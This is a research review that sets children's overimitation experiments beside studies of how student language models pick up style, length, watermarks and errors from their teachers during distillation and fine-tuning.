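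Experiment 2 has several limitations. The number of children who performed a full sequence rose only from 10 to 14, which could easily be chance, and almost half of the taught children did something else. The comparison group came from Experiment 1, so the researchers did not randomly assign children to one experimenter or the other. The script also changed both the experimenter's knowledge and her wish to teach at the same time. Finally, nobody could see how the toy worked, so the extra action was not visibly useless, as it was with the clear puzzle box, and copying it may well have been sensible.

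The model adds a possible explanation to the debate about overimitation. A child who copies a useless step may be reasoning sensibly from the false premise that the teacher chose her actions to be informative. The standard fine-tuning loss has no counterpart to p(a | h), although a trainer can put information about the demonstrator into a prompt.

### What a teacher leaves out

The same reasoning applies to what a teacher doesn't show. If a toy did something else, a helpful teacher who knew about it would have demonstrated that too, so there is probably nothing more to find. *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy* (Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues, 2011) tested this with 85 preschoolers and a toy made of plastic pipes. The toy had a tube that squeaked, a hidden button that turned on a light, a pad that played notes and a mirror inside another tube.

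An experimenter told some children that she would show them how her toy worked, then made it squeak. She gave a second group the same lesson but broke off immediately afterwards because she had forgotten to write something down. A third group saw her make the toy squeak, apparently by accident, and a fourth saw no demonstration. She invited all the children to play with the toy and find out how it worked.

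| Demonstration | Kinds of action tried | Other functions found, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Lesson | 4.00 | 0.72 |
| Interrupted lesson | 5.30 | 1.30 |
| Apparent accident | 5.90 | 1.20 |
| None | 6.15 | 1.15 |

The interrupted lesson is the most informative comparison. Children in that group had the same eye contact, words and squeak as the first group, but they had reason to think the experimenter might have gone on to show them more. If friendly attention from an adult were enough to narrow a child's exploration, it should have narrowed theirs just as much.

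A second experiment, with 64 children, varied who received the lesson. Children found an average of 0.50 other functions when they had the lesson themselves, 0.75 when they overheard it given to another child, 1.31 when they overheard it given to their own parent, and 1.00 when they heard an adult say to herself that she liked making the toy squeak. Bonawitz and colleagues suggest that a lesson for another child also informs the listener, because both children probably know about equally little, whereas a lesson for an adult may leave things out. They admit that children may instead have paid less attention to their parents than to an unfamiliar child.

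They conclude that ostensive cues are neither sufficient nor necessary for children to treat a demonstration as teaching. This is hard to reconcile with Király and colleagues' proposal that infants rely mainly on such cues. But the preschoolers were three or four years older than the infants, and could have learned by then to judge whether someone was really teaching.

### When the better-informed adult is the inefficient one

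These experiments used toys with hidden mechanisms. In *The interaction of social and perceivable causal factors in shaping ‘over-imitation’*, Burdett, McGuigan and colleagues (2018) varied both the visibility of the mechanism and the adult's training. They tested 165 children, mostly aged four to seven, at Edinburgh Zoo, using the clear and opaque boxes from Horner and Whiten's experiment with chimpanzees.

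Each child watched two adults, in varying order. One pulled out the bolts on top of the box, tapped a stick three times inside the useless hole, and then opened the door at the front. The other went straight to the door. Neither took out a prize, so the child couldn't see whether either method worked. In half of the conditions, the experimenter had first taken the inefficient adult behind a low screen and taught her "how to get the prize out". The child could see that there was a lesson but not the box.

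The researchers gave each child a score from 0 to 6 for useless actions, where 5 was an exact copy. These are the results for the six- and seven-year-olds:

| Box | Lesson for the inefficient adult | Children who used any useless action | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | No | 20% | 0.50 |
| Clear | Yes | 26% | 1.13 |
| Opaque | No | 50% | 2.30 |
| Opaque | Yes | 74% | 3.21 |

Hiding the mechanism raised the mean score by about two points both with and without the lesson (p = 0.002 and p = 0.007). When the box was opaque and one adult had received a lesson, significantly more than half of the children followed her, even though they had also seen a shorter method.

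The effect of the lesson is much less certain. It raised the score by 0.63 with the clear box and by 0.91 with the opaque one, and neither difference was significant (p = 0.25 for each). Even averaged over both boxes, the rise is less than twice its standard error. The abstract nevertheless reports that copying increased when children knew that an adult had been taught. The data support a narrower claim, that the lesson and the opaque box together produced more copying than the clear box did. Another complication is that children in the lesson conditions heard the useless tapping one extra time, because the experimenter struck the inside of the box loudly during the lesson so that they could hear.

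The four- and five-year-olds showed no such pattern. When the box was opaque and the adult had received a lesson, their mean score was 1.38, less than half that of the older children. Burdett and colleagues suggest that younger children may not yet understand what it means for one adult to teach another.

In Horner and Whiten's earlier experiments, children who saw only the inefficient method copied it even when the box was clear. In the zoo, most children in both age groups left out the useless steps when the box was clear. The studies differ in other ways, but the most likely reason for the different results is that the zoo children had also seen someone skip those steps.

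### Eye contact and a box that isn't connected

A preprint by Buchsbaum, Tecwyn and colleagues, *Children, but not capuchins, rationally integrate social and physical information* (2025), compares 39 children aged three to five with 21 capuchin monkeys. A demonstrator performed two actions and a reward appeared. The researchers varied how plausible it was that the first action had helped, and how deliberate or communicative the demonstrator seemed. Both factors affected copying in both species. After comparing the behaviour with several Bayesian models, the researchers conclude that children may be unique in taking communicative cues as a sign of teaching. Because both species responded to the cues, the claimed difference is in how they interpreted them, and that claim depends on the models.

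*Sensitivity to Ostension is Not Sufficient for Pedagogical Reasoning by Toddlers* (Tecwyn, Seed and Buchsbaum, 2020) describes the task in more detail. The first action was either on the box that dispensed a sticker or on a separate box that didn't touch it. One demonstrator read from a clipboard and worked the controls without looking at them. Another watched what she was doing but ignored the child. A third made eye contact and told the child to look. Three- to five-year-olds copied the first action even when it was on the separate box if the demonstrator was teaching, but were less likely to copy it there if she ignored them.

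In the Igloo experiment, a visible gap was enough to stop children copying, but a teacher can apparently persuade a preschooler that an unconnected action still matters.

Tecwyn and colleagues gave the same task to 42 toddlers aged 18 to 30 months, who included the first action in only 12% of their attempts, compared with 67% for the older children. The toddlers copied it less when it was on the separate box, but the demonstrator's behaviour had no significant effect. Tecwyn and colleagues conclude that toddlers don't yet reason about teaching. They may be right, but a model of a learner who recognizes teaching fitted the toddlers' behaviour almost as well as the best model did, and the toddlers copied so rarely that there was little copying for any cue to change.

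Teaching cues don't reliably affect preschoolers either. In *Imitation in Chinese Preschool Children*, Wang and Meltzoff (2020) tested 210 four-year-olds in Xuzhou. An adult performed pointless actions on unfamiliar objects, such as stroking a doorbell with a makeup brush before ringing it. For some children she smiled, made eye contact and spoke warmly, while for others she kept her eyes on the object and spoke neutrally. Her manner didn't significantly affect how much the children copied, but whether they had played with the object beforehand did. Wang and Meltzoff had expected the cues to matter little, reasoning that Chinese parents use them less. But the adult's manner also didn't show whether she knew how the objects worked, which the adult in the music and squeaker experiments had made explicit.

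### Telling children how it should be done

An adult can also present a step as the proper way to do something without claiming that it has any effect. Wang and Meltzoff describe an earlier study in which children making a bead necklace copied pointless actions, such as touching each bead to the forehead, only when the adult said something like "everyone here always does this".

The effect of such wording depends on the setting. In *Watch me*, Bach and Pauen (2026) tested 160 German children aged four and five. An adult performed useful and useless actions on a transparent jar containing a cookie, which the child could easily open by unscrewing the lid. Half of the sessions took place in a laboratory with an unfamiliar experimenter, and half at home with the child's own caregiver. In the laboratory, children copied more useless actions when the adult used normative language. At home, the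 wording made no difference. Neither the wording nor the setting had a significant effect by itself.

One possible explanation is that children already know how their caregiver opens a jar and don't take a new rule about it seriously. But the place and the person changed together, so it is impossible to tell which mattered. Still, almost all experiments in this literature used strangers, so their findings may not hold when a caregiver demonstrates.

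The apparent purpose of an action also matters. In *The role of context in “overimitation”*, March, Rigby Dames and colleagues showed 30 children aged two to five ordinary movements done in a peculiar way, such as hopping a coin across a table. Children copied the peculiar manner an average of 0.87 times out of two when the movement led to an obvious goal, such as putting the coin in a box, and 1.53 times when the coin ended up elsewhere on the table. The children may have thought the hopping itself was the goal when they saw no other.

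### How firmly each cue is established

| Cue | Effect on copying | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Other demonstrations succeed without the step, or another adult skips it | Lowers it | Strong: several experiments with different tasks agree |
| The mechanism is hidden | Raises it | Good for six- and seven-year-olds who also see a shorter method; three- and four-year-olds who saw only the long one copied just as much from a clear box |
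| The adult says that she knows how the object works and is teaching | Raises it | Moderate for preschoolers, from small studies with hidden mechanisms |
| The adult makes eye contact and speaks warmly | Sometimes raises it | Mixed: it mattered for some infants and preschoolers, but not for toddlers or Chinese four-year-olds |
| Someone has just taught the adult | May raise it | Weak: no significant effect with either box |
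| The situation explains the adult's odd method | Lowers it in infants | Repeated several times, with one clear failure and no agreed explanation |
| The adult presents the step as the proper way | Raises it in the laboratory | Fairly good there, but absent at home in the one direct comparison |
| The action has an obvious external goal | Lowers copying of its manner | Limited: one small group of experiments |

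Lyons and colleagues told children to leave out silly steps, but this had no detectable effect on copying. Seeing the task done without those steps is the cue that most reliably reduces copying.

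## Style, length and phrasing taken from a teacher

A model fine-tuned on one teacher's answers gets few examples of the task done any other way. If the teacher always sounds confident and writes in lists, the examples don't show that an answer can be good without a confident tone or a list.

### Imitating ChatGPT in 2023

By 2023, several groups had fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers, and some reported that these models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested that claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT output from public sources. About 70 crowd workers compared the fine-tuned models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which, and rated about 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's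 or better.

Almost none of this improvement showed up on benchmarks. After training on the broad collection of conversations, the models scored no higher than before, and sometimes lower, on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving. On Natural Questions, which tests facts found in Wikipedia, a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model fell from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31.

ChatGPT's style carried over much better:

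| Measure | Before training | After 20M tokens | After 150M tokens | A second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Includes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Sounds authoritative, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

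The last column compares ChatGPT with itself, so its scores are roughly the best an imitator could get. The students came close to those scores on every measure, and had learned ChatGPT's tone after only 20 million tokens.

Gudibande and colleagues conclude that the students had learned ChatGPT's style but not its accuracy, and that raters without specialist knowledge often missed the difference. That is probably right, but not all of this style was incidental. Before fine-tuning, the models often failed to follow instructions at all, so learning to give an organized answer to the question was an improvement. The students also produced less toxic text, because they had learned to decline some requests as ChatGPT does.

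Skill did transfer when the demonstrations covered it. The same LLaMA model's score on Natural Questions rose from 20 to 27 when it was trained instead on about 6,000 short factual questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of that test.

Students now often train on a teacher's long reasoning as well as its final answers, and the gains can extend to more kinds of tasks. In *Learning to Learn from Context*, the student of Qwen3.8-2.4T rose from 13.7 to 22.8 on CL-bench. On tests unlike its training questions, it rose from 47.4 to 63.8 on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and from 83.3 to 88.4 on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond. But it fell from 20.9 to 18.7 on SimpleQA, which tests factual recall. Imitation can now improve more than style, although it still seems to be a poor way to teach facts. The starting models have also improved since 2023, so the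 training data may not be the only reason for the better results.

### Three teachers, the same questions

The AllSpark Team built its training set from 3,515 public documents, such as court opinions and game rulebooks. GLM-5.2 rewrote them with different names and numbers so that a model could not answer from memory. GLM-5.2 also wrote the questions, each with a checklist of at least seven items. The team kept a question only if the share of checklist items that a teacher's answer met was at least 40 percentage points higher with the document than without it, which left 9,625 questions. The team then trained three copies of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on these questions, each with a different teacher's reasoning and answers.

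The table gives scores on CL-bench and median lengths in tokens.

| Teacher | Score: teacher | Score: student | Reasoning: teacher | Reasoning: student | Answer: teacher | Answer: student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 20.9 | 19.8 | 2,821 | 2,936 | 1,284 | 1,554 |
| Kimi-K3 | 27.0 | 19.7 | 3,764 | 4,109 | 1,195 | 1,128 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 23.9 | 22.8 | 7,850 | 7,626 | 1,422 | 1,492 |
| None (before training) | – | 13.7 | – | 3,026 | – | 856 |

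The strongest teacher, Kimi-K3, had the weakest student, but only by 0.1 points, or about two of 1,899 tasks. Another teacher, Qwen3.8-2.4T, scored three points lower than Kimi-K3, but its student scored three points higher than Kimi-K3's student.

The AllSpark Team suggests that Kimi-K3's student picked up its teacher's fairly short reasoning but not the ability to make short reasoning work. In their example, the model plays Mervin, a grumpy neighbour who brushes off personal questions. The user has lost a screw and asks whether Mervin has one at home. Kimi-K3's student reasoned for 155 tokens and considered only the practical problem. The student of Qwen3.8-2.4T reasoned for 408 tokens, went through Mervin's instructions one by one, considered whether the question was personal, and passed, as both teachers did.

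This explanation is plausible, but three teachers and one hand-picked example are not much evidence for it. Reasoning length alone also can't explain the students' scores. GLM-5.2's student gained six points without reasoning any longer than the untrained model, and Kimi-K3's student reasoned 40% longer than GLM-5.2's but did no better. A more direct test would train two students on Kimi-K3's answers to the same questions, one on answers with short reasoning and the other on answers with long reasoning.

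### Students do not always become more like their teachers

Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues (2024) looked at a wider range of properties in *LLM See, LLM Do*. They had LLaMA2-7B and Mixtral-8x7B answer 52,000 general prompts, then trained both models and LLaMA2-13B on each set of answers.

Response length changed the most. It more than doubled when LLaMA2-7B trained on Mixtral's answers, and also when Mixtral trained on LLaMA2-7B's, so the models did not simply move towards each other's length. In a second experiment, both models trained on answers drawn at random from LLaMA2-7B, whose own answers averaged 196 tokens. Afterwards LLaMA2-7B averaged 184 tokens and Mixtral 290, so length depended on the student as well as the teacher.

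Other changes had little to do with the teacher. Toxicity rose by at least 8% in five of the six pairings, and Shimabucoro and colleagues think the students may have lost some of their earlier safety training. The students' social bias scores sometimes fell even when the teacher's were higher. A change after fine-tuning therefore does not by itself show that a student copied anything.

Varying the property in the demonstrations is a more convincing way to test whether the student copies it. Shimabucoro and colleagues trained Mixtral on one of ten LLaMA2-7B answers to each prompt and varied how that answer was chosen. Mixtral's score for variety of vocabulary rose from 55.5 to 67.7 with randomly chosen answers and to 79.4 with the most varied ones. Its toxicity score rose from 65.2 to 70.3 with random answers but fell to 43.2 with the least toxic ones. The chosen answers may have differed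 in other ways too, but these effects are hard to explain unless the student picks up the property.

Training on a teacher's answers can also change which answers a student favours when it acts as a judge. LLaMA2-7B picked answers by Mixtral-based models 52.6% of the time before training on Mixtral's answers and 54.9% afterwards.

### Traces that readers cannot see

It is often debatable whether length or vocabulary is incidental, but a watermark is arbitrary by design. The main scheme tested in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) uses a secret key and the two previous tokens to choose a "green list" containing a quarter of the vocabulary, then makes the tokens on that list more probable. The list changes with the preceding tokens, so no particular word stands out, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens in a text.

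"Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive" tests whether a student model picks up a watermark in its teacher's text. The watermark makes the teacher favour tokens from a "green list", which changes with the preceding tokens. The researchers had Llama-2-chat-7B write about 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers with the watermark and as many without it, then fine-tuned Llama-7B on mixtures of the two. Even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked, they could detect the watermark in the student with a p-value below 10⁻⁵. It barely shows in the student's ordinary writing, so they ran watermarked text through the student and checked whether its next-token predictions favoured the green list.

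This experiment also includes the removal test that most studies of style lack. The students learned the watermark, but it did not improve their benchmark scores. They averaged 15.8 on four benchmarks when none of their training text had the watermark and 15.7 when all of it did. On MMLU, a separate test of general knowledge, the scores were 33.6 and 31.0.

People don't seem to notice watermarks either. Annotators compared 6,000 pairs of answers with and without the watermark described in *TextSeal* (2026), which is partly meant to protect models from unauthorized distillation. They had no preference in 79% of pairs and favoured the watermarked answer in about half of the rest.

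It is less clear how long such traces last. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) reports that student models can learn to generate watermarked text, but that fine-tuning on normal text can remove this ability. The mark in *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) was still detectable after further training, but that student was trained without demonstrations and learned a distinctive form of answer and way of solving problems from an evaluator's scores alone.

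#### Identifying the teacher

Student models can carry traces of their teacher even without a watermark. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained copies of GPT-2 on the output of five larger models and tried to identify each copy's teacher. Overall similarity between texts barely helped. Grammatical patterns, such as an article followed by an adjective and two nouns, worked better. A classifier trained on the teachers' most common patterns of four parts of speech picked the right teacher 51% to 71% of the time, depending on the task, against 20% by chance. (These figures are from the paper's results table; its text gives somewhat lower ones.) A classifier that used short sequences of words instead did 2 to 13 percentage points worse on six of the seven datasets and slightly better on the seventh.

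Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, got much better results by comparing the student with an earlier version of itself. Each candidate teacher k answers a set of prompts, and its score is

score(k) = L_before(yₖ) − L_after(yₖ)

Here yₖ is the teacher's answer, and L is the average loss per token that each version of the student assigns to it. The candidate whose answers have become most predictable to the student is probably the teacher. With four candidates, this method identified the right one for all 19 students in the main experiment. The student's loss alone, without the earlier version for comparison, did worse than guessing for two of the three teachers, partly because some teachers' answers are easy for any model to predict. Matching answer lengths was right only 33% to 43% of the time, so length is a poor way to identify the teacher,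 even though students often copy it.

The method needs access to the student's token probabilities, and Rawat and colleagues tested it only on students that distillation had improved. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) compares responses instead. It identified the teacher of 18 of 19 mathematics students and 15 of 19 conversation students, and made no false identifications when the true teacher was not among the candidates.

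Neither score separates a teacher's style from the content of its answers. But Rawat and colleagues also found that students trained on the output of OpenAI's o1 and o3 models copy their clearly superficial habit of using unusual Unicode characters where plain ones would do.

### When the teacher has seen the solution

A trainer can also introduce a difference in style by accident. On-policy self-distillation uses the same model as teacher and student, but only the teacher sees a worked solution to each problem. The aim is to teach the student to reason as if it had the solution. But seeing the solution also makes the model's phrasing shorter and more assertive, with less hesitation. Pan, Tao and colleagues (2026) call this *privilege-induced style drift* in *RLCSD*.

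For each token yₜ in the student's attempt, the training signal is

e_correct = log p(yₜ | problem, correct solution, earlier tokens) − log p(yₜ | problem, earlier tokens)

In mathematical answers, the training signal per token averaged 0.263 on style tokens, such as "Wait" and "Therefore", and 0.083 on task tokens, such as numerals and operators. Part of this difference may arise because the next numeral in a calculation is often nearly certain anyway, so the solution can do little to change the prediction.

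The remedy is to show the teacher a wrong solution as well, taken from one of the student's failed attempts. The prompt is otherwise identical and even labels the wrong answer as correct. This gives a second signal, e_wrong, and training uses the difference:

e_contrast = e_correct − e_wrong

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that seeing either solution lowers the log-probability of "Wait" by 0.5. The two effects cancel, so the contrast doesn't influence how often the student writes "Wait". Suppose also that the correct solution raises the log-probability of the numeral 24 by 0.2 and the wrong one lowers it by 0.6. The contrast is then 0.8, a stronger signal than the 0.2 from the correct solution alone. In practice, Pan and colleagues average over four wrong solutions and use the contrast only to adjust the strength of ordinary reinforcement learning on correct answers.

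These are the average scores for Qwen3-4B:

| Training | Mathematics | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.5 | 60.1 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 77.0 | 63.1 |
| With the correct solution only | 74.8 | 61.5 |
| With the contrast | 78.4 | 68.2 |

Using only the correct solution gave worse results than leaving it out, but using the contrast more than made up for the loss. The contrast also reduced the tendency for answers to get shorter during training. When Pan and colleagues added the contrast to two existing methods, the gains were smaller, at 1.0 and 1.4 points on mathematics and 0.9 and 0.1 points on logic.

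The contrast removes only what the two solutions share, and some of that may be useful. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) points out that a worked solution changes the teacher's notation, structure and style even if it reveals nothing about the current problem. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested this by giving some teachers a solution to an unrelated problem. On average, their students did better than students whose teachers saw only the correct final answer, so an example of how to set out a solution can apparently help more than the answer.

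Another option is to show the teacher less. In *PreSO* (2026), students kept their accuracy when the teacher saw a short hint, but steadily lost it when the teacher saw the full solution. One possible reason is that the teacher relies too heavily on what it sees. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026), full solutions helped the teacher solve hard problems, but a third of its confirmed improvements closely reproduced the solution. The review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) describes a third approach, in which Kara and Ersoy give the teacher a critique that keeps the student's correct steps word for word and rewrites only the mistakes, in the student's own style.

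### When length is part of the skill

Shortening a model's reasoning can reduce accuracy, even though length seems like a matter of style. The AllSpark Team fine-tuned student models on answers from Qwen3.8-2.4T, then trained the best one with reinforcement learning, rewarding each checklist item that an answer met. The team also tried a reward that penalized reasoning longer than 8,000 tokens, and another that gave half its weight to meeting the entire checklist.

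| Training | CL-bench score | Median reasoning | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 22.8 | 7,626 | 1,492 |
| Plus reinforcement learning | 24.6 | 10,481 | 2,569 |
| Plus reinforcement learning, with the length penalty | 20.9 | 4,012 | 1,754 |
| Plus reinforcement learning, with half the reward for a full checklist | 22.8 | 14,398 | 2,116 |

The penalty roughly halved the length of the student's reasoning and left it with a lower score than before reinforcement learning. Much of the length this student had acquired from its teacher was therefore probably not incidental. But the longest reasoning brought no gain over fine-tuning alone, and the 24.6% model failed more often on items that required it not to make things up.

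Untidy reasoning may be useful too. The team reports, without giving figures, that students learned more from a teacher's original reasoning than from a polished version.

The right length of reasoning also depends on the model. Kimi-K3 does well with fairly short reasoning, but its student apparently could not. The children who saw an adult struggle with the top handle of a basket faced a similar mismatch, and most of them found an easier grip. They could feel how hard the basket was to turn, but supervised fine-tuning gives a student no such feedback. Reinforcement learning does, because the student tries its own approach and gets a score.

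On CL-bench, that practice largely removed the difference between the students of GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-2.4T. They were three points apart after fine-tuning, but scored 24.5 and 24.6 after reinforcement learning. On CL-bench Life, whose tasks are less like the training questions, the gap between them widened from 2.2 points to 4.7. The team did not report this step for Kimi-K3's student, which would have been more informative.

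## Mistakes and useless steps in the training examples

Many training sets combine examples from different people or models that make different mistakes but often share habits. Training on such a mixture can make a model copy fewer of the mistakes while reinforcing the shared habits.

### Why scattered mistakes fade and shared habits grow

A student that fits its training data perfectly gives each answer as often as the demonstrators did. People who use the model can then change those frequencies by setting a *temperature* T, which turns the probability pᵢ of option i into

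qᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / ∑ⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

At T = 1 the probabilities don't change. Setting T = 0.5 squares each one and rescales the results to add up to 1. As T approaches 0, the model always picks the most probable option, which is called greedy decoding.

Suppose demonstrators give the right answer 70% of the time and each of three wrong answers 10% of the time. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares these probabilities before rescaling them, so the right answer has a weight of 0.49 and each wrong answer 0.01. The model is then right 0.49 / 0.52, or about 94%, of the time. Now suppose 90% of the demonstrations contain an empty phrase. By the same calculation, 0.81 / 0.82, or about 99%, of the model's answers will contain it.

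| What the demonstrations contain | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, with errors spread over three wrong answers | 70% | 94% | 100% |
| Right answer, with all errors on one wrong answer | 70% | 84% | 100% |
| Right answer, with errors spread over three wrong answers | 40% | 57% | 100% |
| Right answer, with all errors on one wrong answer | 40% | 31% | 0% |
| An empty phrase | 90% | 99% | 100% |

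A low temperature favours whatever is most common, whether or not it is correct. Demonstrators who are usually wrong can still produce a student that is always right, provided they don't agree on the same wrong answer. An empty phrase can even grow from a minority. If 30% of demonstrations open with "Great question!" and the rest are split evenly among seven other openings, the phrase rises to 56% at T = 0.5. (A real model applies the temperature to one token at a time, so these figures are only a guide.)

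In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used this argument to explain how a model can play better chess than the people it imitates. They trained models with 50 million parameters on games by human players rated below a set limit. The models learned to predict the next move from the text of the game, without seeing a board or being told the rules. At a temperature of 0.001, the model trained on players rated up to 1,000 and the one trained on players rated up to 1,300 both reached a rating of about 1,500.

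The effect depends on a low sampling temperature. At T = 1, a perfectly fitted model's expected score is the average of its demonstrators' scores, which can't be higher than the best of them. The most common choice must also be better, on average, than the best demonstrator's, so errors must be scattered rather than shared. Even a single player who makes random mistakes would be enough.

A third model, trained on players rated up to 1,500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1,000-rated player resembles a 1,500-rated player who makes random slips, but that a 1,500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2,000-rated player who makes random slips. They support this with the finding that moves varied less among the stronger players, though they could measure this only in positions that came up often, which leaves out most of the middle of the game.

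Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, found a larger effect when they fine-tuned GPT-2 on statements by 100 simulated experts about fictional people and places. Each expert knew 20% of the facts and held a randomly chosen false belief in place of each of the others. With greedy decoding, the fine-tuned model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. When it was sampled at temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20%.

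People's errors are less independent than that. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the data the errors were random, and in the other they followed a single false rule for each type of problem. He then measured the probability of the correct solution as a share of the total for that solution and every wrong one the error generator could have produced. A model that only matched the frequencies in its data would score 50%.

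For models with 86 million parameters, the correct solution's share was 59.0% against random errors and 48.8% against a consistent false rule. The first figure suggests that training itself filters random errors a little, even without a lower sampling temperature. Under greedy decoding, the two models solved 52.8% and 35.5% of problems, respectively. Smaller models showed no preference for the correct solution on this measure.

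The contrast held in models of up to 3 billion parameters. When a single digit in the problem determined which wrong answer appeared, the correct solution's share fell to about 44%, although it was still more probable than that particular wrong answer. But consistency does not fully explain the results, because models still shifted from one false rule toward the correct solution. That rule altered only the first multiplication in each solution, and Krestnikov has no explanation backed by measurements for the shift.

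*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) also reports that models working with long numbers coped well when as many as 80% of the labels in a final round of training were random. The models' own errors, presumably because they followed a pattern, did more damage than random errors at a similar level of accuracy.

Incidental features are often shared across demonstrations in this way. If every demonstration opens with praise for the question, the training data contains no other openings to outweigh that habit.

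### Whether a strong student copies a weak teacher's errors

Averaging is little help when all the labels come from one teacher with systematic blind spots. A student may still do better than its teacher if it already knows something about the task. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this with models from the GPT-4 family. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They measured the result as

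gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Each term is an accuracy, and the ceiling is the larger model's accuracy when trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was roughly GPT-2 level.

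The students copied some of their teachers' mistakes. They agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, which is possible only if they shared some errors. This is weak evidence of copying, because most of these tasks had two possible answers, so two models that both got a question wrong must have given the same answer. The change in students' accuracy during training is better evidence. When the teacher was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen every example once. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap on language tasks, although finding that peak requires the correct labels.

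Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues suggest that the errors of smaller models may be hard for pretrained models to fit. They also added a loss term that rewarded confident predictions, including ones that contradicted the teacher. This reduced copying and raised the share of the gap recovered on language tasks to nearly 80%. But they warn that human errors may be easier for future models to imitate, because those models will have trained on so much human writing.

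Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out which errors a simple student inherits. Their student can learn only a limited set of functions, as when a trainer freezes a model and fits a linear layer on top. Let e be the teacher's error. It splits into a part e_in that the student can represent and a part e_out that it can't. With unlimited data, the mean squared errors are

teacher: ‖e_in‖² + ‖e_out‖²

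student: A + ‖e_in‖²

where A is the error left over because the student can't represent the truth perfectly either. The student copies e_in in full and loses e_out, so it beats its teacher whenever ‖e_out‖² is larger than A. In one of their examples, the teachers' average error is 5 in two different situations, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other. A teacher's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how good its students will be.

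On this account, giving a student more capacity should make it copy more errors, but Burns and colleagues found the opposite. The difference may come from pretraining and from stopping early. A large pretrained model can often find the true pattern before it learns the teacher's errors. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) prove that a simple neural network with enough data can correct its teacher's labels early in training, and observe that further training can make the network worse. This fits the rise and fall that Burns and colleagues saw, but neither piece of theory covers ordinary fine-tuning of a language model.

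### Damaged reasoning traces

A *reasoning trace*, the steps a model writes before its final answer, is the closest match to the puzzle-box demonstration. Like the adult's actions, the steps lead to a result, and an experimenter can corrupt some of them and test whether the student model still succeeds.

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on about 4,600 reasoning traces generated by QwQ-32B-Preview. They damaged the traces in various ways and compared the resulting models' average scores on four mathematics benchmarks.

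| Traces used for training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 56.7 |
| Correct | 66.3 |
| Ending in a wrong answer | 63.1 |
| Sentences with "wait" and similar words removed | 63.0 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, leaving only the written solution | 49.5 |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5 |

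Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters much more than the content of its steps. The table broadly supports this, but some of the smaller differences may be noise. Removing 20% of the sentences with "wait" and similar words lowered the score by 4.0 points, while removing half of them lowered it by only 0.4. One of the benchmarks has just 30 problems. It is therefore hard to say whether training on wrong answers did any harm.

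The averaging argument offers an explanation for why replacing 70% of the digits with random ones had a small effect, while replacing all of them caused a collapse. With 70% replaced, the correct digit still appears in 37% of cases and each wrong digit in only 7%, so the correct one remains by far the most common. When all are replaced, every digit is equally common and the traces carry no information about which is right.

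Shuffling the steps produced behavior that resembled overimitation. More than 92% of that student's responses began with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. Deleting two-thirds of the steps had a similar effect. That student used such words 45 times as often as before training and wrote nine times as much, but its score fell from 56.7 to 53.5. Both students copied the look of careful reasoning without gaining the benefit. This is reproduction rather than persistence, because nothing in the training traces showed that the words were useless.

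#### Traces that end in a wrong answer

Later work supports the finding that students can learn from traces even if the final answers are wrong. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) reports that training only on such traces gave students most of the improvement in mathematics that correct traces did. Correctness also made only a small difference in science, coding and general reasoning.

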